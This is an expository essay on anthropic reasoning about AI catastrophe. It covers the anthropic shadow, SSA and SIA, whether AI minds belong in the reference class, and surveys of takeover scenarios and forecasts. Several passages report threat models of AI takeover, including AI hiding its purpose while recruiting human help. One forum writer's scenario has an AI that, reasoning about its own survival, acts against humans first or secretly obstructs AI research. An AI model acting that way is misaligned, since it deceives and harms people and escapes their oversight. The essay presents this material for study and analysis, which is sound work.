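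Crisford tests the idea with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at herself, pulls the trigger and survives. If her survival teaches her nothing, she should still think it equally likely that she holds either gun, and a trivial reward should persuade her to switch guns for a second shot. But a player who always keeps her gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, which is roughly her chance of having picked the safer gun. A player who always switches has to use the dangerous gun once, so her chance is about 1 in 1,000. An outside bettor would back the player who keeps her gun. Crisford makes the same point about two planets, one of which has far more catastrophes than the other. People who evolved on one of them and found few catastrophes in its past would be unwise to move.

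Jonas Moss defended the correction in the comments on Crisford's post by distinguishing a bird's-eye view from a worm's-eye view. The bird's-eye likelihood allows for life not surviving, and has the same form as the 2010 paper's formula for a series of disasters. The worm's-eye likelihood divides this by (1 − p + pq)^n, the probability that life survives all n periods, because a worm can only find itself in a world where life survived. In the example with one eruption in 11 periods, the bird's-eye view favours the lower rate by 72 to 1, and the worm's-eye view favours the higher one by 3.9 to 1. Moss compared the selection to someone outside the universe drawing worlds until one has a blue sky. That person should correct for it, as should a researcher who seeks out centenarians. Crisford replied that nothing guarantees a blue sky if only one world is drawn.

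Moss at first saw nothing odd in the idea that surviving the guns teaches the player nothing about the danger. He changed his mind when Crisford turned the example into a choice between keeping the gun and switching. Moss concluded that the worm's-eye player is inconsistent, because she treats her survival as certain when she estimates the danger but as uncertain when she decides whether to fire again. He later marked his original comment as no longer endorsed, but he remained uneasy about treating non-existence as something people could have observed.

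Will Howard made a similar argument in the 2024 discussion of Thomas, and also withdrew it. Howard imagined a game in which a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, dies if it is red, and otherwise puts it back. After an unknown number of rounds, she must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Everyone who reaches the choice has seen no red balls. Howard thought that such players would always underestimate the danger and always draw again, so they would do better to keep their initial estimate.

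An invented example shows where this goes wrong. Half the jars contain 1% red balls and half contain 30%, so the average risk at the start is 15.5%. After ten draws, about 904 of every 1,000 players with the safer jar are alive, compared with 28 of every 1,000 with the dangerous jar. Another draw would kill only about 1.9% of all these survivors, so as a group they are right to prefer another draw to the 10% risk. Those with the dangerous jar make a bad choice, but few of them are left. Howard accepted this after simulating the game, although he noted that he had not proved there are no exceptions.

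A person can choose well without updating the probabilities. Another commenter in that discussion keeps the odds between a high and a low risk at 50:50, but weights each possibility by the chance that she would be alive to act on her decision. For the two guns, the weights are 0.999 for the safe one and 0.001 for the dangerous one, which leads to the same choice as an ordinary update.

Christopher King argued in 2023, on more general grounds, that death needs no special rule of inference. For the purpose of making decisions, he treats an agent as a tree of choices, and death is where the tree ends. In this sense, a reinforcement-learning system "dies" whenever a training episode ends, even though its code still exists. If each dead player instead became a ghost who could not affect anything, the world would go exactly as before, so any strategy that was good in the original game would be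 good in the new one. In the new game, no player ceases to exist, so there are no missing observers to correct for. King concludes that if the ordinary update is right in the new game, it must also be right in the original.

A critic objected that a ghost might suffer, which would give the player a new reason to avoid death. King answered that, by his definition, the ghost begins to exist only when all experience ends. The critic also proposed two rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers, and suggested that survivors learn about the danger too late to use the information. But someone who survives the first shot knows that the gun has more than one chamber, and she still has to decide whether to take the second. If the gun might have either two chambers or six, her survival is evidence for six, because her chance of surviving was 5/6 with six chambers and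 1/2 with two.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that the pattern of inference in anthropic arguments applies to anything a selection process might have picked out, including fish and coins, and not only to observers.

### Many inhabited planets

A second defence relies on the many-worlds version of the model. With enough inhabited planets, some will survive even a very high rate of catastrophes, so the existence of survivors somewhere shows little about the rate. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related point in the discussion of Thomas. Most planets cannot support life, but nobody is surprised to live on one that can, because observers could not exist on any other kind. He asked why the same reasoning should not apply to catastrophes. Trammell replied that Earth's long record is growing evidence that Earth is safe, though it gives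 no reason to think that other planets are.

The forum essay *nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* applies this defence to nuclear war by analogy with a dispute about God. Some people infer a designer from the fact that the universe seems finely tuned for life, and critics reply that the inference is much weaker if many other universes exist. In the essay's analogy, other versions of Earth correspond to these other universes.

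Even if there are many planets, the shadow also depends on how an observer reasons about her position among all observers, and neither of the usual assumptions, SSA and SIA, produces it. Trammell considers a world that lasts at most two years, with one observer in each year. The risk of extinction after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Under SSA, the chance of being the observer in the second year is 1/4 if the risk is high (half of such worlds get that far, and half of the observers in those worlds live in the second year) and 9/20 if it is low. An observer in the second year should therefore assign the high risk a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. SIA gives the same answer, as does ordinary updating on a coin that landed heads when its chance of heads was either 1/2 or 9/10.

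In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor finds that SSA and SIA also agree about the Cold War. She supposes that such a conflict would have either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. For someone alive after it, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis falls to 1.1% under both assumptions. The starting probability is 50% under SSA but about 44% under SIA, because SIA gives more weight to worlds with more people.

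The researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that Trammell's world contains only one planet. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, SSA gives an observer in the second year a 0.385 probability of high risk, compared with 0.357 under SIA. Trammell attributed the gap to the doomsday argument, which makes SSA favour worlds with fewer observers from the start. Part of this effect remains in the second year because the fate of the other planet is still unknown. Surviving to the second year still lowers the observer's probability of high risk. Finnveden found this explanation convincing.

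The full shadow returns only if the reference class is limited to observers at the same stage of their planet's history, a restriction Crisford calls arbitrary. Suppose a vast number of planets share a single unknown eruption rate, and Jack reasons as if he were drawn at random from everyone alive after exactly 11 periods. Some such people exist whichever rate is true, so his survival no longer favours either rate. Only the middle row of the table remains, and his single eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. But if half the planets had the higher rate and half the lower, the count of planets with blue skies would apply again, and Jack should be almost certain that he is on one of the safer planets.

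Alexander thought these assumptions might be no stranger than others people accept when reasoning about observers. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for such a reference class, and Finnveden called it "wild". Finnveden also did a quick search and found no mention of reference classes or SSA in the 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues.

For AI, the defence would also depend on whether civilisations face the same hazard. They might, if any sufficiently advanced AI tends to escape its builders' control. But if the danger depends mostly on how particular companies and governments behave, it would vary between civilisations, and humanity's survival would again be evidence that its own hazard has been low.

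## Whether AI minds belong in the reference class

Even if the reference class is limited to one stage of a planet's history, we still have to decide which minds at that stage belong to it. AI makes this harder because the minds that remain after a takeover might not be human and might greatly outnumber the humans they replaced. If they belong to the class, anyone who uses SSA should reason as if she might have been one of them, so their number affects what she should conclude from the absence of a takeover so far and what future she should expect. Thomas would ignore their number because he thinks that learning which observer one is provides no evidence about a hazard.

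### Why AI minds might belong

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom gives two reasons for excluding rocks from the reference class. A rock cannot bet, so it cannot be right or wrong, and nobody could be unsure whether she was a person in one room or a rock in another. Neither reason excludes an AI system that can examine its own past. Such a system could bet, rightly or wrongly, that no takeover had happened. If it woke in a dark room with no information about its body, it might not know whether it was a person or a machine. It could also ask why it existed so early or so late among all observers, which is the question behind the doomsday argument. Bostrom suggests that perhaps no mind is too intelligent to belong to the class.

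The philosopher John Leslie, who did most to develop the doomsday argument, gives an example that also favours a broad class. He imagines a plan to raise three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. A woman learns that she is one of these people, but not which batch she is in. Leslie says she should be almost certain that the larger batch is female, even though her genes meant she was bound to find herself female whichever batch was larger. If all 5,003 people bet that the larger batch shares their sex, 5,000 of them win. The same argument would apply to a plan to create a small batch of AI systems and a large batch of humans, or the reverse. A human participant should bet that the larger batch was human.

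If the reference class excluded machines, it would also be hard to say where the class ends. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines replacing a human brain one neuron at a time with microprocessors that perform the same computations. The person's behaviour never changes, and she notices no difference. If the right computations are enough for a mind, as Bostrom assumes here, the result is the same mind on silicon. Anyone who excludes that mind has to say which neuron's replacement removed it from the class. An AI system trained from scratch would be much less like a human, but engineers could also reach a similar system by altering the silicon mind in small steps.

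### Why a human might leave them out

People who apply SSA to humanity's future already know that they are human, and Bostrom's theory lets them use that knowledge. He divides each observer's life into "observer-moments", brief stretches of experience, and allows different moments to have different reference classes.

He illustrates this with the machine that creates either one man with a black beard or two men with beards of different colours. Each man now spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. Under ordinary SSA, seeing a black beard raised the probability of the one-man world to 2/3. But if the man, once the lights are on, includes in his class only the moments of men who know their beards are black, the probability stays at 1/2, because everyone in that class sees a black beard in either world. Bostrom defends this by pointing out that the man has lost information as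 well as gained it, because he can no longer truly think "I don't know the colour of my beard". A person who knows she is human could similarly use a class that contains no AI minds.

Bostrom claims only that the narrow class is permissible, and knowing what one is cannot settle who else belongs in one's class. Suppose there are three rooms with one man in each. On one theory two of the men have black beards, and on another only one does. A man who can see his own black beard should favour the first theory, by 2 to 1 if all three men are in his class. He can reach this answer only if his class includes men without black beards, though he knows he is not one of them. Cosmologists likewise need classes that include observers with different evidence. In a large enough universe, for any given measurement, somebody will have a delusion that matches it. If a class contained only observers with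 exactly the same evidence, no measurement could favour one theory of such a universe over another.

The three rooms hold three men on either theory, however, whereas a takeover might change the total number of observers. The astronomer Brian Lacki thinks this difference is crucial. In *The Noonday Argument* (2021), he supposes that fish outnumber humans by a hundred to one and asks whether fish are conscious. Under SSA with a broad class, being human is strong evidence that they are not. But eight billion humans are conscious either way. Being human would be surprising only if conscious fish replaced conscious humans, leaving perhaps 80 million of us, which Lacki calls absurd. Future AI minds will not reduce the number of humans alive today either.

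Lacki also argues that a broad reference class leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the idea that she is the only conscious being. About 10^11 humans have been born, so under SSA the probability that she would be this particular person is at most 1 in 10^11 if the others are conscious, and 1 if they are not. Updating on this raises her probability for solipsism to about 99%. Few people would accept this, although Leslie might reply that the starting probability should be even lower.

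### A takeover that could already have happened

Including AI minds in the reference class can change how reassuring it is that no takeover has happened. Suppose a takeover would leave no humans, but ten AI observers for every human there would otherwise have been. The observer ratio s is then 10 if AI minds belong to the class and 0 if they do not. As before, the hazard h is either 0.5 or 0.05, with equal prior probability.

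Suppose 100 worlds share the same unknown hazard. Each has 1,000 people at this date, unless a takeover has replaced them with 10,000 AI observers.

| | Hazard 0.5 | Hazard 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| People in worlds without a takeover | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| AI observers in worlds with a takeover | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of observers who see no takeover | 9% | 66% |

An observer who reasons as if drawn at random from everyone in these worlds assigns a 9% chance to seeing no takeover if the hazard is high, and a 66% chance if it is low. By Bayes' rule, seeing no takeover raises the probability of low hazard from 0.50 to about 0.88 and lowers the average hazard from 0.275 to about 0.105, roughly half the 0.205 that the ordinary update gives.

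If AI minds belong in the reference class, they reverse the anthropic shadow. Survival becomes stronger evidence of low hazard, because most minds would be in worlds with a takeover if takeovers were common. In this example, the probability of low hazard cannot rise above 0.95, however many AI minds a takeover produces. If AI minds do not belong in the class, the probability stays at 0.50.

With only one world, SSA gives 0.66 instead of 0.88. Every observer alive at this date sees whether a takeover has happened, so the share who see the actual outcome is 100% either way. The number of observers therefore makes no difference, and only the ordinary update remains.

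SIA also gives 0.66, even with many worlds. Because of the AI observers, the high-hazard hypothesis has 550,000 observers compared with 145,000, and SIA raises its starting odds in proportion. But only 50,000 of the 550,000 see no takeover, while 95,000 of the 145,000 do. The AI observers raise the starting odds and lower the chance of being human by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and leave the ratio of 95,000 to 50,000, as in the ordinary update.

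The 0.88 figure therefore requires SSA, many worlds, a hazard they all share, and a reference class that includes AI minds. If half the worlds had one hazard and half the other, the answer would be 0.66, as it was for planets with different eruption rates.

### Minds that come after us

The numbers are more extreme for the future. Two hypotheses might agree that 2 × 10^11 humans will ever live, about twice as many as have lived so far. On the first, no other observers ever exist, while on the second, AI minds follow and bring the total to about 10^15 observers.

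If AI minds belong to the reference class, SSA works as it did in the comparison of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans. A birth rank of about 10^11 is 5,000 times more probable if no AI minds follow, so the odds shift towards that hypothesis by a factor of 5,000. Someone who began 99% confident that AI minds would follow should lower that confidence to about 2%. If AI minds do not belong, both hypotheses have the same total number of observers in the class, so the odds do not change and she should remain 99% confident.

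SIA cancels this shift too. Including AI minds multiplies the second hypothesis's starting odds by 5,000, and learning one's early birth rank then divides them by 5,000, so under SIA it doesn't matter whether AI minds belong to the class. The cancellation is exact only if both hypotheses have the same number of people with one's own memories and evidence. If the AI minds later ran many simulations of the present that contained such people, SIA would favour that future.

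Accepting SIA means accepting some counterintuitive conclusions. Bostrom rejects it because of his Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which SIA makes a philosopher confident that the universe is very large before anyone has looked. Lacki notes that SIA could favour a large universe by a factor of 10^100 without any observations. He also describes an immortal person whom experimenters wake once if a coin lands heads and on a trillion successive days if it lands tails, erasing her memory each night. Under SIA, she is so sure of tails that she would hardly believe the experimenters if they told her the coin had landed heads.

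Lacki thinks the doomsday argument is just as presumptuous in the other direction. With a broad reference class, it can count against a populous galactic civilisation by a factor of more than 10^40. If astronomers found such a civilisation, the argument would favour a hoax as the explanation, even if the prior chance of a hoax were one in a billion. Similarly, someone who included AI minds in her reference class might reject good evidence that they were already very numerous.

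### Whether the answer should depend on the class

Bostrom offers a way to judge such arguments without first deciding who belongs in the reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of the book, he proposes that a scientifically sound conclusion should hold for any reference class a reasonable person might choose. His explanation of why drivers so often find themselves in the slow lane meets this standard, because for almost any sensible class of drivers, more people are in slow lanes than in fast ones at any moment. The explanation would fail if, for instance, people in slow lanes became so bored that their brains stopped working.

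The doomsday argument is much weaker because it requires a class that includes people or their successors in the distant future, who may have different beliefs and interests and whose minds may run on different structures. Bostrom calls this "a very strong assumption", which a reasonable person can reject. He thinks the argument has more force against a future with huge numbers of people very like us than against one with huge numbers of minds of any kind.

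By this test, neither of the AI calculations is sound if it relies on SSA. With many worlds, including AI minds raises the probability of low hazard from 0.50 to 0.88, and in the calculation about the future it creates a shift of 5,000 to 1 where there was none. Passing the test doesn't make a conclusion true. Lacki points out that solipsism passes very well, since the argument for it works whether the class contains all observers, all vertebrates or only humans alive now. Failing the test is still a reason for doubt, because two reasonable people with the same evidence could reach very different answers.

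Leslie was less worried about the choice of reference class. In passages that Bostrom quotes in *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie argued that the warning holds even for the next few centuries, which would be heavily populated if no disaster struck. He thought it unlikely that people would transfer human thought to machines in that time and come to call the machines human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie also suggested that the class can depend on the question. Someone asking whether any descendants will survive may include all of them, even three-armed or godlike ones, while someone interested only in people like us may leave the others out.

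Bostrom objects that this gives one person several incompatible answers to the same question. Suppose she is sure that humans and people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out together, and she gives this a 25% chance of happening before 2100. People have known about DNA for only a few generations, so if the species lasts, she is much earlier among all the humans who ever know about it. She gets one probability of extinction from the class of all humans and another from the class of people who know about DNA, and no starting probability can make both correct.

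### Doom as replacement

Bostrom and Leslie both allow that "doom" might mean something other than the end of all minds. One possibility Bostrom lists is that humans develop into "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. The argument would then show only that humans will probably make this change before vastly more of them have been born. Leslie's approach gives the same result for someone who asks only about people with minds like ours. An AI takeover would also count as doom if it ended human births and AI minds did not belong to the class.

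The choice of reference class can reverse the direction of the argument. Suppose a long human future would contain 10^14 births, while a takeover would stop human births at 2 × 10^11 and lead to 10^15 AI minds. If only humans belong to the class, SSA favours the takeover by 500 to 1, because people alive today would be less unusually early among all humans. If AI minds belong too, SSA favours the long human future by 10 to 1.

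Even with a human-only reference class, the doomsday argument does not imply that people will die out soon. Bostrom notes that a smaller population is compatible with very long survival. If AI systems took control and kept ten million humans alive, each for about 80 years, around 125,000 people would be born a year, and another 10^11 births would take 800,000 years. The argument therefore cannot distinguish early extinction from a very long period of disempowerment with few people.

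### Predictions that AI minds will be rare

Some writers include AI minds in the class and conclude that there will not be many of them. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) begins with animals. If many animals are conscious, humans are a tiny minority of observers and far more intelligent than most, so a randomly chosen observer would probably not be human. Pereira responds by weighting each observer-moment by the size of the mind that has it, so a human moment counts for more than a mouse moment. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. He suggests that the weights might come from integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, which scores how far a system's parts work as a unified whole.

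Pereira then applies these weights to AI systems that exceed the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If anyone builds one such system, he argues, many will probably follow, and if they are conscious, their large minds will account for most of the experience that ever occurs. Humans would then be very atypical, so he concludes that people will probably not build such systems. He thinks this also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is shorter than 100 miles makes it less likely to be longer than 10.

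If each AI mind in the earlier example counted for 1,000 humans, the odds against the AI future would be 5 million to 1 instead of 5,000 to 1. Pereira considers two ways such minds might exist without dominating. Future computers might mostly run simulations full of human-level minds, but he argues that detailed simulations use too much computing power for this to be likely. AI systems might also lack consciousness, as John Searle argues with his Chinese Room, in which a person follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding any of it, as a computer supposedly does. Pereira replies that understanding might belong to the whole system, and that Searle allows for conscious machines built more like brains.

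The argument has a weakness even before it is applied to AI. Pereira adopts the weights because humans would otherwise be untypical, then uses the assumption that humans are typical to rule out larger minds. Someone could instead accept that humans are untypical, or leave mice out of the reference class. Pereira admits that nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to outweigh all the other animals. His conclusion also requires the widest possible reference class, so it does badly on Bostrom's test.

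A forum writer started from much the same premises but suggested that the AI systems that fill the future may not be conscious. If they were, a random observer should expect to be one of them rather than a human. The writer gave this idea little weight and thought it more likely that the whole style of reasoning was unsound.

In one reply's thought experiment, two universes each contain 10^11 humans whom AI eventually kills. In one universe, 10^50 conscious AI minds follow, and in the other the AI is not conscious. A human who uses SSA with a broad reference class should be almost certain that she is in the second universe, but if all the humans reason this way, half of them are wrong. SIA gives each universe a probability of 1/2, which matches how the humans are distributed. The original writer answered that only about 1 in 10^39 of all observers would be wrong, since the AI minds know where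 they are. But this answer counts the AI minds' correct beliefs in favour of a rule that misleads half the humans who use it. The example is less decisive if only one of the universes exists, because the humans are then either all correct or all mistaken.

### An AI system that counts itself

If AI systems can ask about their place among observers, they can also apply the doomsday argument to themselves. Another forum writer considers an AI system that counts only AI systems in its reference class. It would conclude, with 95% probability, that the total number of AI systems that will ever exist is less than 20 times the number so far. If the number so far doubled every year, it would reach this limit in a little over four years. The chance that the sequence of AI systems would end before the next doubling would be about 50%, however many times the number had already doubled.

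The writer worries about what such a system would do. If it wanted to survive, it might act against humans first because it expected them to shut AI systems down, or it might try to prevent the creation of rivals. If it wanted to help humanity, it might secretly obstruct AI research or impose extreme safety measures. The writer multiplies a series of guesses to estimate a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe from this cause, but says the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A system that used SIA would not expect an early end on these grounds, though it might suspect that it was in a simulation.

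The example also shows that a human and an AI system with identical information could make very different forecasts if each counts only its own kind. The human has a birth rank near 10^11, while the AI might be among the first million of its kind. Bostrom's theory allows this without contradiction because different observers may use different reference classes, but the forecasts then depend on more than the shared evidence about AI.

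### A lesser disaster that delays AI

In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Karlin reasons from observer-moments to expect a disaster short of extinction in the next few years. He assumes that advanced AI is close, dangerous and hard to control, and that most observer-moments belong to worlds that survive, because those worlds go on to have large populations that remember or simulate their past. On these assumptions, we should expect to be in a surviving world, and if AI would otherwise soon destroy our world, something must delay AI first. Karlin's two main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, and an AI-assisted biological attack that turned people against AI. He guesses that a conventional war would delay advanced AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

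Karlin admits that the assumption about observer-moments may be false, that AI might be safe or far off, and that waiting might be more dangerous than going ahead. One commenter objected that the theory amounted to magic, since few people would take it seriously if Karlin had said that God protects civilisation. When another replied that life on Earth had survived for four billion years, as if by a miracle, the answer was that selection effects explain this no better than divine intervention does.

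A third commenter accepted the reasoning but disputed the numbers. A delay can make a world typical only if many more observers live during it than lived before it. Five years would add far too few, and the commenter thought the delay would have to last about a thousand years at today's level of civilisation. Constant drone warfare could cause such a delay if it destroyed every large data centre and chip factory but spared the small workshops that build drones.

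Neither SSA nor SIA supports Karlin's first step without further assumptions. Suppose a doomed world has 10^11 observers and a surviving world has 10^15, with the same number of early humans in each. Under SSA, finding oneself among the early humans favours the doomed world by 10,000 to 1, and under SIA it favours neither. To get a result that favours the surviving world, Karlin must assume that its inhabitants create many more minds in our position, for example by simulating their ancestors. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether such simulations would be conscious.

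His argument also depends on AI takeovers leaving few observers. If a takeover produced trillions of conscious AI minds that belonged to the reference class, and they remembered or simulated the people who came before them, worlds with a takeover would have as many observer-moments as any others. There would then be no reason to expect a war or a plague to prevent a takeover.

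## Scenarios and forecasts of who would be left

How many observers an AI catastrophe would leave depends on how it happens. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Loss of control could lead to deliberate killing, unintended deaths, or a world in which most people go on living under AI rule.

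### Attempts to kill everyone

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied whether AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

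Vermeer's team doubts that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would be too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. Those living far from any target might still have books, instruments and people trained to use them, so they could record what had happened.

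Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. But his team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them in another way. People in those communities would know that a plague had struck, though they might never learn that AI was responsible. If they spent most of their time growing food, their grandchildren might know little about the plague beyond a story passed down to them.

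Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team found that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The victims could watch the temperature rise and might identify the gas before they died.

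The team concluded that to cause human extinction, AI would have to adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. If Vermeer is right, any AI system that killed everyone would still be running when the last people died, which matters for whether any observers would be left.

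Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that AI systems in control of the world would not need to hurry, because they would have billions of years to kill everyone. They could order part of the population to kill the rest, or ask a small group to build a weapon under a false pretext. On this view, isolation would only delay the deaths of the remaining communities.

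Human attackers using AI would probably find it harder to kill everyone than an AI that could carry on alone afterwards. A terrorist group that released an engineered disease might die of it too, and would have few ways to find people on remote islands. Misuse might therefore leave human observers but no working AI systems, because nobody would maintain the power stations and data centres.

### Deaths that nobody intended

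Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describe extinction through the growth of AI-run industry, which could happen without anyone intending it. The two accounts are compatible because Vermeer's team considered dangers that already exist, while Greenblatt assumes a far larger industry in the future.

Greenblatt thinks that AI systems with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. The small cost of sparing people would come mainly from delay to their expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. It depends on what they preserve:

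- Keeping the Earth's environment intact would be the most expensive option, though still probably less than a billionth of the resources that the AI systems would eventually command.
- Keeping people alive in shelters would be cheaper.
- Keeping them only as "uploads", which are digital copies of their brains, might cost around a trillionth, or even less.

These options would leave observers with very different evidence about the past. People on an intact Earth could keep their archives and continue studying history. People in a shelter would have whatever records they brought or the AI systems gave them. Uploads could remember the world before the takeover, and might keep records for as long as their computers ran. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as alive if they agreed to be uploaded, but as dead if they would object even on reflection. Both groups would still be observers, because both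 could remember the past.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why AI systems with a slight preference for sparing people might still not do so, even if it took few resources. They might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss. Several of them might be competing so fiercely that none could risk slowing down. Or they might never get round to it, as large organisations often neglect easy tasks that have little to do with their main work.

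### Losing control without mass death

AI systems might also gain power without killing many people. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss how human-level AI systems could come into strategic conflict with people through sheer numbers, if millions of them ran much of the economy and many weapons systems. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people might lose control without such a conflict. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation, and that dependence would weaken as AI took over the work.

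At first, gradual disempowerment would leave nearly everyone alive, with their schools, newspapers and libraries. Whether people could later investigate what had happened would depend on how much freedom they kept. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but people may still make many choices in their own lives, from a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their future. A historian who had lost only political control could still investigate how it happened. Without autonomy, people might be unable to decide what to study, even if billions were alive.

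Cappelen and colleagues also describe near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically smaller for thousands of years. They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but not loss of political control alone. Because loss of autonomy counts, humanity can fail to "survive" in their sense while billions of people are alive.

### The dispute over total extinction

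Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that superintelligent AI would defeat humanity as easily as the best chess programs defeat human players. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay that disputes their near-certainty, describes them as expecting AI to kill in ways no human could foresee. If they are right, the limits that RAND found in known weapons offer little reassurance, because AI could use other means.

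A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right on all three, it is unclear what AI systems would do with the people they defeated, since systems able to kill everyone would not have to do so.

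Greenblatt agrees with the defenders of near-certain extinction that indifference would be fatal, but they disagree about whether AI systems would be completely indifferent. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to spare people. They might have picked up some concern for humans in training, or they might expect a reward from others who care about humans, such as aliens they meet later. A more speculative possibility is "acausal trade", in which two parties that never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict the other's behaviour. Greenblatt thinks that even if few such beings cared about humanity, they could offer enough to make up for the tiny amount of resources needed to keep it alive.

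A reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the logic but put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader thought that if developers had made AI care about people in the right way, there would probably have been no takeover, and that a distorted form of that care would more likely lead AI systems to fill computers with crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day. The reader gave more weight to aliens, but noted that they would have to care about the loss of humanity in particular and not see a trillion other happy beings as making up for it.

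Another forum writer doubts that AI systems would weigh the consequences so calmly. A discovery, perhaps in a physics experiment, might upset the systems' understanding of the world so badly that they killed everyone, despite great harm and risk to themselves. This writer expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Greenblatt's strongest point is that sparing people would take only a small share of the resources available to AI, since the Earth is small compared with the resources in space. His 85% figure is much less secure, because nobody has observed what goals AI systems with total power would have. The case for certain extinction has the same weakness, since an AI able to kill everyone might still have a reason to stop before it did.

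People might also die during the takeover. Greenblatt expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of the population, because they would find it harder to gain or keep power while many people were alive to resist. However, such systems might need human allies for a time. A weaker system therefore isn't necessarily less deadly, although it would have more trouble finding and killing the last survivors.

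### What forecasters have estimated

Many public forecasts cannot show how often people would survive, because they combine extinction with other outcomes. Axios points out that some people use "p(doom)" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers gut feelings. The 2.6% estimate in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* also combines outcomes, since it covers misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone".

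The group AI Impacts has the same problem in its surveys of AI researchers. It asks for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. A researcher who answers 10% may think that everyone would die, that everyone would live on without power, or anything in between. The answers therefore can't be used to work out a survival share, however many researchers take part.

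The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separated outcomes more clearly. Its 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Even "extinction" could therefore leave thousands of people, perhaps enough, by Vermeer's estimate, for humanity to recover.

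The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters that used a similar threshold for catastrophe. The survey asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains an assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

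| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts give little information about how many people would survive. A disaster that killed 11% of people would count the same as one that killed everyone, and a takeover that killed nobody would not count. Respondents in 2026 also disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold, since some expected smaller incidents to lead to protective rules first.

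The 2022 figures are mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI models went on to achieve on three standard tests, and domain experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. However, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence about whether someone can predict who would survive a takeover.

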